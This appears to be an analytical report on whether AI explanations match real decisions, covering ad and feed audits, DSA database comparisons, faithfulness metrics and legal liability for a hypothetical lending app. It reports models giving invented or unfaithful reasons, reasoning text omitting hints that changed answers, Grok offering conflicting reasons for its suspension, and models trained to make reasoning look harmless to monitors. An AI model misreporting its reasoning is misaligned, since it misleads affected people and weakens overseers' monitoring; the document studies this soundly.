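Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general beliefs about what causes such behaviour. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment often gave much the same reasons as the participants. Mayne and colleagues ran a version of this test on models, and the model explaining itself did slightly better than the outsiders. Plunkett and colleagues, however, cite more recent research in which people sometimes described their own decision-making accurately.

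A company could fairly reply that a loan officer's explanation may be no more faithful than a language model's. That weakens the case for holding machines to a standard that no employee could meet, but it does not make a false explanation more useful to an applicant. Models are also easier to test. A lender can rerun a model on the same application without the late payment a thousand times in an afternoon, but an employee would remember the original application.

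### One explanation given to one customer

Suppose the lending app uses a language model to decide on applications, and the model refuses an applicant and gives a late bill payment as the reason. Someone with access to the model could test this explanation by running it 100 times on her original file and 100 times on the same file with the late payment deleted. If the model refuses her 95 times with the late payment and 94 times without it, the payment made almost no difference and the explanation is probably false. The main exception is a file that contains several reasons, each sufficient for a refusal. If refusals drop from 95 to 20, the late payment mattered and the explanation is correct, though it may be incomplete.

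The tester could also change something the explanation did not mention, such as the applicant's postcode. If that changes the result, the explanation left out a real influence. But this method finds only the influences that the tester thinks to check. Even a hundred changes with no effect would not prove that the late payment was the whole reason, especially if some facts matter only in combination.

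Repeated runs show how the model tends to treat the applicant's file, but it may have behaved differently on the day it refused her. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same input can produce different answers and different explanations, so a single run is not definitive evidence. The lender would also need to have kept the same version of the model, with the same instructions and settings, because if the supplier has since replaced the model, the test only shows how the replacement behaves.

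Published failure rates are weaker evidence about her letter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text omitted hints in 75 percent of the cases where they changed its answer. That rate comes only from exam questions with planted hints, so it does not mean that a letter from the same model is 75 percent likely to be false. Mayne and colleagues likewise warn that their measure describes an average and cannot guarantee any single explanation. Such rates do give a lender good reason to test its own model on its own kind of decision before it sends these letters.

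Looking inside the model could in principle reveal more about the particular decision, but a credit file is far longer than the prompts Anthropic traced by hand.

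## Studies of explanations in products on the market and of how users take them

Outsiders can rarely rerun a company's model on a customer's file, but they can check some of the company's explanations if they control or already know one of the facts involved. For example, an advertiser knows which audience it chose, and someone who sets up a test account knows whether that account has ever posted a comment. Most of the evidence about real products therefore concerns advertisements, video feeds and content moderation rather than loans.

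### Buying advertisements to check Facebook's reasons

Facebook has a "Why am I seeing this?" button next to each advertisement. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested the explanations this button gives by buying ads themselves. They asked 35 co-workers and relatives to install a browser extension that recorded their Facebook ads and the explanations. They then aimed ads for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice at these volunteers, usually bidding about three times the suggested price so that the ads would be shown. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer. The researchers compared the resulting 254 explanations, shown to 14 people, with their own targeting choices.

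Most of Facebook's ad explanations gave one reason as definite and then listed others that "may" apply. In 79 experiments, the ads targeted people who matched two or three attributes, but Facebook never disclosed more than one of them. When the attributes were of the same type, it disclosed the more common one in all 52 explanations. For example, when an ad targeted people interested in both video games and photography, Facebook mentioned only video games, which interested 915 million users against 659 million for photography. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive attribute by adding one that almost everyone matches.

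In 65 experiments, Andreou and colleagues set no location for their Facebook ads, yet every explanation said that the advertiser "may" want to reach people in the user's location. They call this misleading but not incorrect, because Facebook had only said "may". A court might judge it more harshly, because Facebook had the advertiser's settings and did not need to guess, and many readers would take the sentence to mean that the advertiser had chosen their town.

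A sample of 14 people cannot show how often Facebook's explanations misled users in general, but one incomplete explanation is enough to prove that they were not always complete. The researchers also tested only how Facebook explained the advertiser's choice of audience, not how it explained the auction that its software then runs to decide which of the eligible ads each person sees.

### What has changed in advertising since

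Meta, Facebook's owner, now encourages advertisers to let its AI find the audience, so the auction and the software behind it matter more. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) studied 3,868 ads collected from 201 Facebook users after this shift. For 67 percent of the ads for local services and events, Facebook gave only generic reasons, such as being over 18 and living in the United States.

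Castleman and Korolova consider these explanations unfaithful, but they had not bought the ads and did not know the real targeting. A local dentist may have asked for any adult in the country and let Meta choose which of them saw the ad. The explanation would then correctly report the dentist's choice but omit why someone two streets away saw the ad. This problem is harder to fix than the one in 2018, when Facebook could have corrected most of the errors by copying the advertiser's settings into the explanations.

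Meta has since changed its ad explanations. Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026), in *A Year Under the DSA*, analysed 38,011 of them from Facebook users in Germany between 2017 and 2025. After a redesign in 2023, Facebook began to separate the advertiser's choices from what Meta's systems had inferred, for example that the user had interacted with ads about travel. But it also removed some details, such as a targeted employer or level of education, and often no longer disclosed where the data had come from. Burgess, Carah and colleagues (2024), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, found that the explanations did not always match how Meta's system works.

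Speed may be part of the reason. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who worked on these explanations at Meta, describe having to produce each one in about one to two seconds for a system that chains several machine learning models. That leaves little time to test whether each explanation is faithful.

Google's explanations on YouTube are much vaguer. Benzaamia and colleagues classified 98.9 percent of the reasons in their YouTube sample as broad, such as "Your activity". They also ran 60 searches from four new profiles with different privacy settings and found 11 ads that all four profiles received. Google listed search terms as a reason only for the profile with personalisation and search history switched on. For the others, it listed only the time of day and their general location. The researchers conclude that Google used search terms to target all four profiles but disclosed this to only one. That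 is the most likely explanation, though they had not placed these ads and could not see the advertisers' settings.

In another test, the researchers knew what targeting they had chosen because they bought the YouTube campaign themselves. They selected only a country, France, and left Google's automatic optimisation switched on. Google's public ad archive also listed demographic information and contextual signals, and attributed all three choices to the advertiser. Either Google's software had added the other two, in which case the archive named the wrong party, or nobody had used them. One campaign is not enough to calculate an error rate, but the test is the closest recent equivalent of the 2018 experiments and, like them, found a false statement.

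### Checking TikTok against accounts that did nothing

TikTok gives users reasons for the videos it recommends. Some of these reasons are claims about the user's own behaviour, which makes them unusually easy to check. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used automated accounts and controlled everything the accounts did. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 percent of the videos it recommended to that account.

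That statement is false however the recommendation software works, because the account had made no comments that could have caused the recommendation. A lender would make the same error if it blamed a refusal on a late payment when the applicant's file contained no late payments. But the test detects only reasons that contradict the record. If the account had commented once on a cooking video, the same explanation would have looked reasonable under every cooking video, whether or not the comment had any influence. The real share of unfaithful explanations for that account could therefore be higher than 34 percent.

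Mousavi and colleagues also found that TikTok always included some generic reasons, such as that a video was popular in the user's country. These may often be true, but they don't explain why TikTok chose one popular video over another.

The 34 percent figure applies to one account at the time of the study, and TikTok may have corrected the fault since. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* tried to repeat earlier studies of TikTok's recommendations with automated accounts and found that the earlier results often held only for a short time. A regulator that wanted to act on the 34 percent figure today would have to run the test again.

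### Platforms that contradict themselves about moderation

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to send each statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public EU database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) points out that platforms that fail to submit these records risk investigation and sanctions. Platforms must also publish regular transparency reports with totals, so researchers can compare a company's two accounts of the same activity.

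Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, compared eight large social networks' own reports with their records in the database, using all 353 million records from its first 100 days. X reported that its software sometimes acts on posts without human review, but it marked all its database records as not automated. Facebook and Instagram reported that they removed most violating content automatically, but they marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. TikTok's figures for automation in the two sources differed by about 50 percentage points.

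Some of these contradictions may come from unclear definitions. The database's guidance called a decision fully automated if no human took part in the "decision-process", but did not define that process. Meta might have counted employees who check its software's general accuracy as taking part. The reports also covered a slightly earlier period than the records. Neither point explains how X could report no automation at all.

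The European Commission introduced standard templates for the reports in July 2025, partly to make such comparisons easier. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci repeated the exercise with 630 million records from the second half of 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026). X still marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram still reported no fully automated decisions in the database. Several platforms also gave conflicting counts of how often they had acted. The table shows the counts for restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms. These counts should match.

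| Platform | In the EU database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | none listed | 20.87 million |

Different labels cannot account for all of this discrepancy, because LinkedIn's records of all kinds totaled fewer than 200,000, compared with the 4 million restrictions in its report. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) adds that many platforms do not clearly explain how they compile their statistics, so it is hard to tell which of two conflicting figures is wrong.

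When a platform contradicts itself, at least one of its statements is inaccurate or doesn't mean what it appears to mean. That could be enough for a regulator to start asking questions. But the comparison reveals little about the reasons given to individual users, which could be invented even if the platform's totals matched. The records don't include the posts themselves, so nobody could use them to discover that a platform had cited a post's caption as the reason for removing it when a logo had triggered the removal.

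### Credit notices and chatbots

Very few audits of this kind appear to cover the products where a false explanation could do the most harm. No published study seems to have compared a sample of real credit refusal notices with the models that produced the refusals. The letters researchers have tested came from models they had built or set up themselves. Outsiders cannot buy loan refusals the way researchers bought Facebook ads, and applying for a loan with invented details can be a crime.

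Chatbots' accounts of their own actions have mostly become known through incidents. In August 2025, X briefly suspended the account of xAI's chatbot Grok. Users asked Grok why, and it gave several different reasons. A user who saw only one of these answers would have had no obvious reason to doubt it. Elon Musk, who controlled both companies, then wrote that the suspension had been a mistake and that Grok did not know the reason for it.

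*Behind the Feed* (2026) catalogued 210 notices, labels and controls on six social platforms and found that users could seldom verify them, especially those about recommendations. The study did not test whether they were accurate.

### Whether an explanation changes what people do

An explanation counts as material in consumer law only if it is likely to affect a consumer's decisions. Even an empty reason can do so. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed to a bare request and 93 percent agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference. People may examine a reason more carefully when more is at stake, as with a loan.

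In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had thirty people use a prototype that recommended meals. Each person got real explanations, empty ones or none. People given empty explanations trusted the prototype about as much as those given real ones, although a study with about ten people in each group could easily miss a difference.

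Larger experiments suggest that explanations can also make people accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed news headlines to 1,192 people. An AI's false verdict on a headline misled them more when it came with a deceptive explanation than when it came alone. Explanations were less convincing when they did not logically support the verdict, but an invented reason for refusing a loan usually does support the refusal.

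These explanations were arguments about meals, texts and headlines, not claims about how a system had reached a decision about the reader. Research on advertising is closer to the latter case. Castleman and Korolova cite earlier studies of people who received incomplete or incorrect explanations. These people were reluctant to blame the algorithm and formed their own theories, which misdirected their attempts to control what they saw.

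Reasoning text raises a further problem because it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which step in a model's reasoning text had influenced a later one, then checked their answers against the effects of altering the text. People were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The experiment did not test whether they believed the text was a true record, but it shows that reading it as one gives a poor idea of which steps mattered.

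None of this proves that a particular credit message is material. A regulator could test that fairly cheaply by showing one group of people the lending app's message and another group a version that included the high card use, then asking both what they would do before applying again. If the first group chose to wait for old inquiries to disappear and the second chose to pay down their cards, the omission would have affected the first group's decisions.

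## Whether presenting a rationale as the system's own reasoning could create liability

No court appears to have decided whether a company is liable for presenting an invented rationale as its AI system's own reasoning. The closest rulings concern vague credit notices, a hotel ranking and a wrong answer about air fares. How a court would apply them depends a good deal on where the customer reads the rationale.

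Suppose the lending app refuses the applicant because of her short credit history and high card use, but a language model writes that her income is too unstable. Her income played no part in the decision. The app could put the model's explanation in a refusal notice, a chatbot's answer to "why was I refused?", or a panel labelled "Reasoning" next to the result.

### The refusal notice

A lender has little room to dispute liability for an inaccurate notice, because the notice is a factual statement about a past decision and the lender sends it in its own name. This is true whether a language model or a trainee drafts it.

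If a scoring model made the decision, a false reason is fairly easy to detect by comparing the letter with the factors the model scored. If a language model read the file and decided, that comparison is harder, and a plausible letter proves very little about the model's actual reasons. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests whether a model that names the right legal rule relied on it, by keeping the facts of a case the same, swapping the rule for an unrelated one and checking whether the verdict changes. A letter that cites the lender's genuine policy on unstable incomes could still be false if the model didn't rely on that policy.

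The applicant can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), and regulators can enforce it. She can show a violation without proving that the false reason changed what she did. A separate federal law bans deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), abusive practices include those that materially interfere with a consumer's understanding. A false reason for a refusal could fit that description. In the EU, a data protection authority could treat the same letter as unfair processing, and national authorities could enforce the new consumer credit rules.

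### The chatbot

The exact wording matters more with the chatbot. "Lenders often refuse people with unstable incomes" is true general information, but "We refused you because your income is unstable" is a claim about the applicant's case. After the Air Canada decision, a lender would struggle to argue that its chatbot's answer was not the lender's own statement.

A customer service chatbot may have no access to the decision or its records, in which case any specific reason it gives is a guess. The applicant may be able to show that something is wrong without seeing the model, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the lender's notice. If the notice gives her card use as the reason and the chatbot gives her income, the lender has to disavow one of those reasons. She would need a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, since it might answer differently the next day.

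The chatbot's answer can also fall under the laws on refusal notices. If an American lender leaves the reasons out of its first notice and sends applicants to the chatbot for them, its answer is arguably the statement of reasons that the ECOA requires. In Europe, the GDPR prescribes no form for an access request, so an applicant's typed question may count as one, and the lender would owe the applicant an account of the procedure it actually applied. A company that added the chatbot as a convenience may not expect either result.

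Even if neither law applies, consumer law does, because the answer could easily affect whether and when she reapplies. In a draft statement on AI accuracy quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the FTC accepts that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against brevity and clarity. That might excuse giving only one of two real reasons, but it probably wouldn't excuse giving a reason that played no part in the decision.

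### The "Reasoning" panel

The panel's main claim is its label, "Reasoning", which the lender chose. The lender could say that it never adopted the text inside as its own view, because that text often reads like working notes, such as "income looks unstable, so repayment is doubtful". The label can mean that the model wrote this text before it answered, which is often true, or that the text shows why the application failed. Under the FTC's test, the lender is liable for the second meaning if it is false and reasonable consumers would understand the label that way.

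The text also varies in how false it is. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, sort unfaithful reasoning text into three groups. The text is actively misleading when a model justifies an answer that a hint had given it. It is partially useful when the model makes an error in its written steps and corrects it without writing the correction down, because the answer is still right. It is "lossy, not false" when the model also took a shortcut that it left out. A court could similarly distinguish false explanations from incomplete ones. A panel that attributes the decision to the applicant's income is false, while one that mentions her card use but not her short history is incomplete, and for the incomplete one she would have to show that the omission misled her.

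A refused applicant might act on the panel just as she would on a letter. Someone who asks a general chatbot for a recipe makes no obvious decision based on its reasoning text, so materiality would be harder to prove. If only the lender's staff see the panel, consumer law has little relevance, and liability depends mainly on what the software firm promised the lender.

Of the three designs, the notice creates the most liability risk. The law requires the lender to give accurate reasons, so it cannot avoid the risk by saying nothing, and the applicant can sue over them directly. The chatbot ranks second, but could create as much risk as the notice if the lender uses it to deliver the required reasons. The panel creates the least risk because its claim is the vaguest and no law requires the lender to display it, although its text may well be the least faithful.

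### How providers describe their reasoning displays

The text in a reasoning panel is often a summary rather than the model's own words. Anthropic tells developers in its guide, *Thinking*, that "what you see is never the raw chain of thought". A different model writes the summary, and on newer models developers receive no text unless they request it. Anthropic cites preventing misuse as a reason for summarising and says the summary preserves the key ideas. OpenAI also withholds the raw text but lets developers view "a summary of the model's reasoning". Google says in *Gemini thinking* that its summaries "provide insights into the model's internal reasoning process" and that developers should analyse them to understand failures. Another version of the guide describes them as "summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts".

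Anthropic promises consumers more. *Using extended thinking*, its help page about older models, advises people to expand the thinking section "to understand how Claude arrived at its conclusion" and adds that this can be valuable for learning and verification. The page describes the text as a summary, but neither it nor Google's guide warns that the text may misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

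An app can add its own errors to the reasoning it displays. Some newer Anthropic models write short progress notes for the person watching them work. Anthropic explains that at one display setting, developers cannot distinguish these notes from summaries of reasoning, so an app could easily mislabel them. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, people complained that summaries often came back empty. One developer worked around this by having another language model write a "fake" reasoning for the interface.

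If the lending app showed filler in the panel, the panel would no longer be the safest design. The text would describe reasoning that never took place, and the lender would know it. A regulator could prove the case from the code that generated the filler, without an expert on neural networks. The case would resemble that of Delphia, an investment adviser that advertised machine learning it had never built.

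### Disclaimers and admissions

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to protect the lender much. Most readers would take it as a warning about wrong answers, not as an admission that the lender's explanation of its own decision might be invented. *Algorithmic UDAP* argues that disclaimers probably do not cancel the overall impression of reliability when a company has led people to rely on its AI for advice. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC's draft requires a disclosure to be prominent enough to change what consumers expect. OpenAI's warnings helped it in the Walters defamation case, but the reader there was testing a general chatbot and did not believe the answer.

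A lender that writes "These reasons may be inaccurate" on a refusal notice must still give accurate reasons. The disclaimer could even make the lender's position worse, because it suggests that nobody checked them.

A specific warning beside the panel would change what the lender is claiming. If it said, "A separate program wrote this summary. It may leave out what decided your application," someone who read it could hardly say that the label misled her. Such a warning is probably the best defence available for the panel, but it also makes the panel nearly useless as an explanation.

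An admission in a company's research or safety documents does not correct the impression of an applicant who has never seen it, but it is evidence of what the company knew. Anthropic wrote in a research post that there is "no specific reason" why the reasoning a model reports has to match how it really reached its answer. OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by Gizmodo, that the model's reasoning text had become substantially harder to monitor. Most consumer law claims do not require knowledge, but it can lead to a presumption that the statement was material, to civil penalties and, under the ECOA, to punitive damages for reckless disregard.

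The same documents could protect a provider against claims by the lender, which had the chance to read them, and make it harder for the lender to claim ignorance to the applicant. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility that awareness of the problem will let developers disclaim responsibility for it, but they leave the question of companies' liability to future research.

It would be bad if honest research became the main evidence against the companies that publish it. In the United States, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 gives companies some protection, because it generally stops a claimant from using a later improvement, such as a new warning, to prove earlier negligence. It does not cover research the company published before the refusal. But a company gains little by not testing, because it can often be liable for what it should have known, and because an advertiser needs evidence for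 its claims before it makes them.

### "Reasoning" as a figure of speech

An applicant can believe that the panel shows how a loan app reached its result without believing that the software is conscious. So although a company could correctly argue that "thinking" and "reasoning" are metaphors, and that nobody believes the app literally thinks, the argument is mostly irrelevant. If a garage tells a driver that "the car's brain detected a fault" when the car detected nothing, the statement is false even though "brain" is a metaphor.

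Companies can also make claims through the names they choose. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) warns that a financial company that calls its software something like "NeuralAdvisor" may be making an implied claim about AI, even if the fine print contains a careful disclaimer. A company that labels a rationale "Reasoning" may be doing the same, since that word seems at least as informative as "Neural".

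Some evidence suggests that people take the label literally. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna complained after finding that the logs on his computer contained no reasoning text and that the text Anthropic supplies is a summary. One blogger's complaint proves little about consumers, but researchers may be better evidence, since they ought to be harder to mislead. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning text, and 217 relied on it as an account of what the model was doing, either in their main method or in an argument about safety. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did so. An AI classifier makes some errors, but if over a fifth of specialist papers treat the text as a real record, it is hard to call a loan applicant unreasonable for doing the same.

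The argument is stronger for a company that uses "reasoning model" only as a product category in technical documents. Developers know the term, and courts judge a statement by its intended audience.

### The company did not know

The lender might honestly have believed its language model's explanation, but in most consumer law cases that would not affect its liability. In comments for the think tank TechFreedom on the FTC's draft, Sayyed (2026) calls it well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability for deception.

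The draft gives the lender a better argument. According to Inside Privacy, the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering of a model's answers from hallucinations, and thinks that inaccuracies due to technical limits generally raise less concern. An invented reason for a refusal looks like a hallucination. But the FTC was considering whether a company had broken an implied promise to aim for accurate answers, whereas a lender that writes "we refused you because" has made a specific claim about something it did. Having a language model write the explanation, when the lender could have copied the factors from its scoring model, was also a business decision rather than a technical limit.

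### Free speech and platform immunity

In the United States, a company might argue that the First Amendment protects what its model writes. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) makes this argument for AI output in general. It relies on Supreme Court rulings that protect video games (*Brown v. EMA*) and platforms' choices about which posts to show (*Moody v. NetChoice*). EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the FTC treats an AI system like a measuring instrument that can be clearly right or wrong, even though people make judgements at every stage of building one. ACLU (2026) takes the more moderate view that some uses of AI models are protected speech and others are not.

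These arguments are much weaker for a lender's statement about its own decision. The Supreme Court has held since *Central Hudson* (1980) that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. A lender could reply that a refusal is not an advertisement, because it offers nothing for sale. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), however, the Court gave a false credit report reduced protection partly because it concerned a purely private matter, and a false reason for refusing one person's loan is about as private.

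Platform immunity is an even weaker defence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services and their users from liability as publishers of information that someone else provided. The lender gave the language model her file, asked it for a reason and sent the result in its own name. It therefore helped create the sentence about her income, which weakens any argument that the model's supplier provided it. The lender's duty under the ECOA also arises because it refused her credit, not because it published something. The EU's Digital Services Act would not help, because its exemption for hosting services covers material that users supply.

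### Private claims

A regulator usually does not have to prove that anyone lost money, but a person who sues often does. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people need a concrete injury to sue in federal court, even when a company has broken a statute. Part of the case concerned letters in the wrong format, and the Court noted the lack of evidence that anyone but Ramirez had opened them. An applicant who threw her notice away may therefore have no case in federal court, while one who acted on the false reason has a stronger one. The Court of Justice of the EU was somewhat more generous in *Österreichische Post* (2023), holding that a breach of the GDPR does not justify compensation by itself, but that the harm need not be serious or financial.

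Suppose the applicant believes her income was the problem and waits six months to build up a steadier record. Meanwhile, she borrows $10,000 elsewhere at 20 percent interest, when the app would have charged her 8 percent. The mistake costs her about $600. To recover it, she must show that she would have paid down her cards if she had known the real reason, and that the app would then have approved her. She could use the lender's model to prove the second point if a court ordered the lender to disclose it.

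#### Contract

Contract law fits poorly here because a refused applicant has no loan agreement. She may have agreed to the app's terms of use, but those are more likely to limit the lender's liability or require arbitration than to promise a true explanation.

Her claim would be much stronger if she had paid for the explanation. Suppose the app sells a £5 monthly subscription that "shows you exactly why you were refused". Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes a term of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when buying the service or making later decisions about it. A subscriber who received invented reasons could claim some of her money back. A 2019 EU directive gives similar rights to people who buy digital services. It excludes financial services but could cover a general chatbot that displays its reasoning.

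#### Negligent misstatement

English law has allowed claims for careless statements that cause financial loss since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). In that case, an advertising agency lost money by relying on a bank's assurance about a company's finances. The House of Lords accepted that a duty of care could apply to such statements, but the bank won because it had given its opinion "without responsibility".

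The law gives consumers more protection against disclaimers like that. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor valuing a modest house for a mortgage lender failed to notice that the chimney had no support. The lender passed the report to the buyer, and the chimney later collapsed. The Lords held that the surveyor could not rely on his disclaimer, because it was unreasonable to make an ordinary buyer bear the loss. A refused applicant resembles that buyer in some ways, because she depends on an expert assessment that she did not commission and cannot repeat. But the surveyor knew the buyer would probably rely on his report to buy the house. The lender that refused the applicant would argue that it was only closing a file and had not agreed to advise her on what to do next.

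Courts in many other countries are more reluctant to compensate for purely financial loss. German tort law generally allows such compensation only in limited cases, such as when the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant. The applicant might then have to persuade a court that the rules on explaining credit decisions are such a law.

#### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) would not cover the applicant's $600, which is a pure economic loss. The directive compensates only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, and one of its recitals specifically excludes pure economic loss. For the harms it covers, the directive expressly treats software as a product and does not require the injured person to prove that the manufacturer was careless.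 It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

Another recital states that information is not a product. A manufacturer would argue that a false explanation is only information, even if it caused an illness. If that argument succeeded, people who receive false explanations would lose the procedural help they most need. Under the directive, courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

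The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive might also have helped claimants, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), it would have presumed a causal link between a company's fault and its AI's output if the claimant showed that the company had broken a relevant law, that its negligence had probably influenced the output, and that the output had caused the damage. National law would still have determined whether financial loss counted as damage.

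### Whether liability would make companies explain less

Some legal scholars worry that liability for careless statements would mean fewer useful ones. Jane Bambauer's *Negligent AI Speech* (2023) discusses why American courts have been slow to hold speakers liable for honest mistakes, and what that reluctance should mean for AI. *Public Comment re* (Inserra, Huddleston and Londono, 2026), a response to the FTC's draft by three Cato Institute policy analysts, asks the agency to use its powers over AI accuracy with restraint because of the effects on innovation and expression. These works concern AI output in general, but the argument applies to explanations too. A company can avoid the risk of lawsuits over wrong answers from its "Why was I refused?" button by removing the button.

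Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell asked in 2024 whether language models have a legal duty to tell the truth. They found only limited, sector-specific duties in EU law and proposed a broader one for the companies that provide the models. Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), doubt that current methods can reveal the actual reasons for a decision, and therefore oppose making such explanations a general legal requirement. According to *CoreThink* (2025), Wasserman-Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach concluded in 2023 that explanations produced after a decision often fail to provide due process, and that relying on them fully can mislead or even harm people.

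A false explanation can be worse than none, as the lending app example shows. An applicant who gets no reason knows she is missing one, and can ask again, complain to a regulator or check her credit file. If the app falsely tells her that the reason is her unstable income, she may accept the refusal, and if she contests it, she will send payslips, which don't address the real reason.

English judges had a similar argument about job references in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1995). A company had carelessly given a former salesman a damning reference, and he could not find work in the industry. Most of the Lords held that an employer owes the subject of a reference a duty of care. Lord Keith dissented, fearing that employers would become less frank. Lord Slynn answered that employers might give fewer references, but that more careful ones could be more valuable. Both were arguably right,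 since employers still give references but many now confirm only a job title and dates.

Something similar could happen to explanations, but only where they are voluntary. A lender that must give reasons cannot respond to liability by giving none. It could give only a list of factors, which Regulation B allows and which would be better than a fluent but made-up explanation. Losing explanations is a more realistic concern for chatbots and panels.

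Liability is probably not the main reason companies hide reasoning text, because they already hide it even though no court has ordered them to pay. Besides misuse, they worry about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on their model's output. OpenAI cites distillation as a reason for restricting how developers carry reasoning between models.

A subtler danger is that companies would keep the text but train their models to make it look harmless. If a lender could lose a lawsuit because its model's reasoning mentioned a postcode, its supplier would have a motive to penalise such mentions in training, with the effect that Google found by accident. This is a serious argument against liability for what a model writes in its reasoning, but a weak one against liability for what a company claims about that text. A court could impose no liability for the raw text and still hold the lender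 responsible for presenting it, or a substitute, to an applicant as the reason she was refused.

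## How to measure whether an explanation matches a decision

Most claims that a lender invented its reason for refusing an applicant depend on showing that the reason did not produce the refusal. Someone who can run the lender's model can test this by changing the applicant's file and checking whether the result changes as the explanation implies. Researchers have turned this idea into formulas, but different formulas can give opposite results about which of two explanations is better.

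### What official standards mean by an accurate explanation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that develops measurement methods, proposed four principles for explainable AI in its report 8312, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). A system should give reasons for its results, its users should understand those reasons, the reasons should be true, and the system should work only within the limits of its design. Phillips and colleagues call the third principle "explanation accuracy", which requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. They distinguish this from the accuracy of the decision itself, and note that a clear but false explanation could satisfy the first two principles.

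NIST sets no minimum score for explanation accuracy. Its report allows different measures for different audiences, because a short explanation for a customer omits details that an engineer would need. Researchers were still developing measures in 2021, and the report describes several without choosing one.

A newer standard is ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies. It includes a clause on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. A March 2025 draft defined an explanation as an understandable expression of either a "rationale", which identifies what affected the decision, or a "justification", which only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it played any part.

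Under the draft's definitions, a letter that attributes a refusal to a late payment counts as an explanation if a late payment would justify a refusal, even if it did not affect the model's decision. A company that advertises explanations in line with the standard has therefore not necessarily promised explanations that match how the model reached its decisions. A buyer who wants that match should ask for rationales.

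### Three measures

All three measures use a number, *s(x)*, for how strongly the model supports its decision given the file *x*. For a refusal, *s(x)* could be the probability that the model assigns to "refuse". *R* is the set of factors named in the explanation.

Sufficiency tests whether the stated reasons would have been enough on their own:

*sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R left in)*

Sufficiency measures how much support for the decision disappears when the tester removes everything except the stated reasons, so a lower number is better. If support for refusing an applicant is 90 percent on her full file and 85 percent on her late payment and inquiries alone, sufficiency is 5 percentage points, which means those two reasons gave nearly as much support as the full file.

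Comprehensiveness tests whether the decision depended on the stated reasons:

*comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R taken out)*

A higher comprehensiveness score is better. If removing the late payment and inquiries lowers support for the refusal only from 90 to 80 percent, comprehensiveness is just 10 points. Those two reasons could still have been enough to justify a refusal by themselves, even though the model would probably have refused the applicant without them.

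Infidelity applies to feature attributions, which give a number for every factor:

*infidelity = average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²*

Here *I* is a change the tester makes to the file, and *φ* is the list of numbers in the explanation. Multiplying each number by the change in its factor and adding the results gives *φ·I*, the effect predicted from the explanation. The rest of the formula is the change's actual effect. If the explanation gives the late payment 3 points and removing it lowers the score by 5, the error is 2 and its square is 4. The tester averages these squares over many changes, and a perfect explanation gets zero.

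Shanklin and colleagues take the first two formulas from a 2020 paper by DeYoung and colleagues on explaining how models classify text, and the third from a 2019 paper by Yeh and colleagues.

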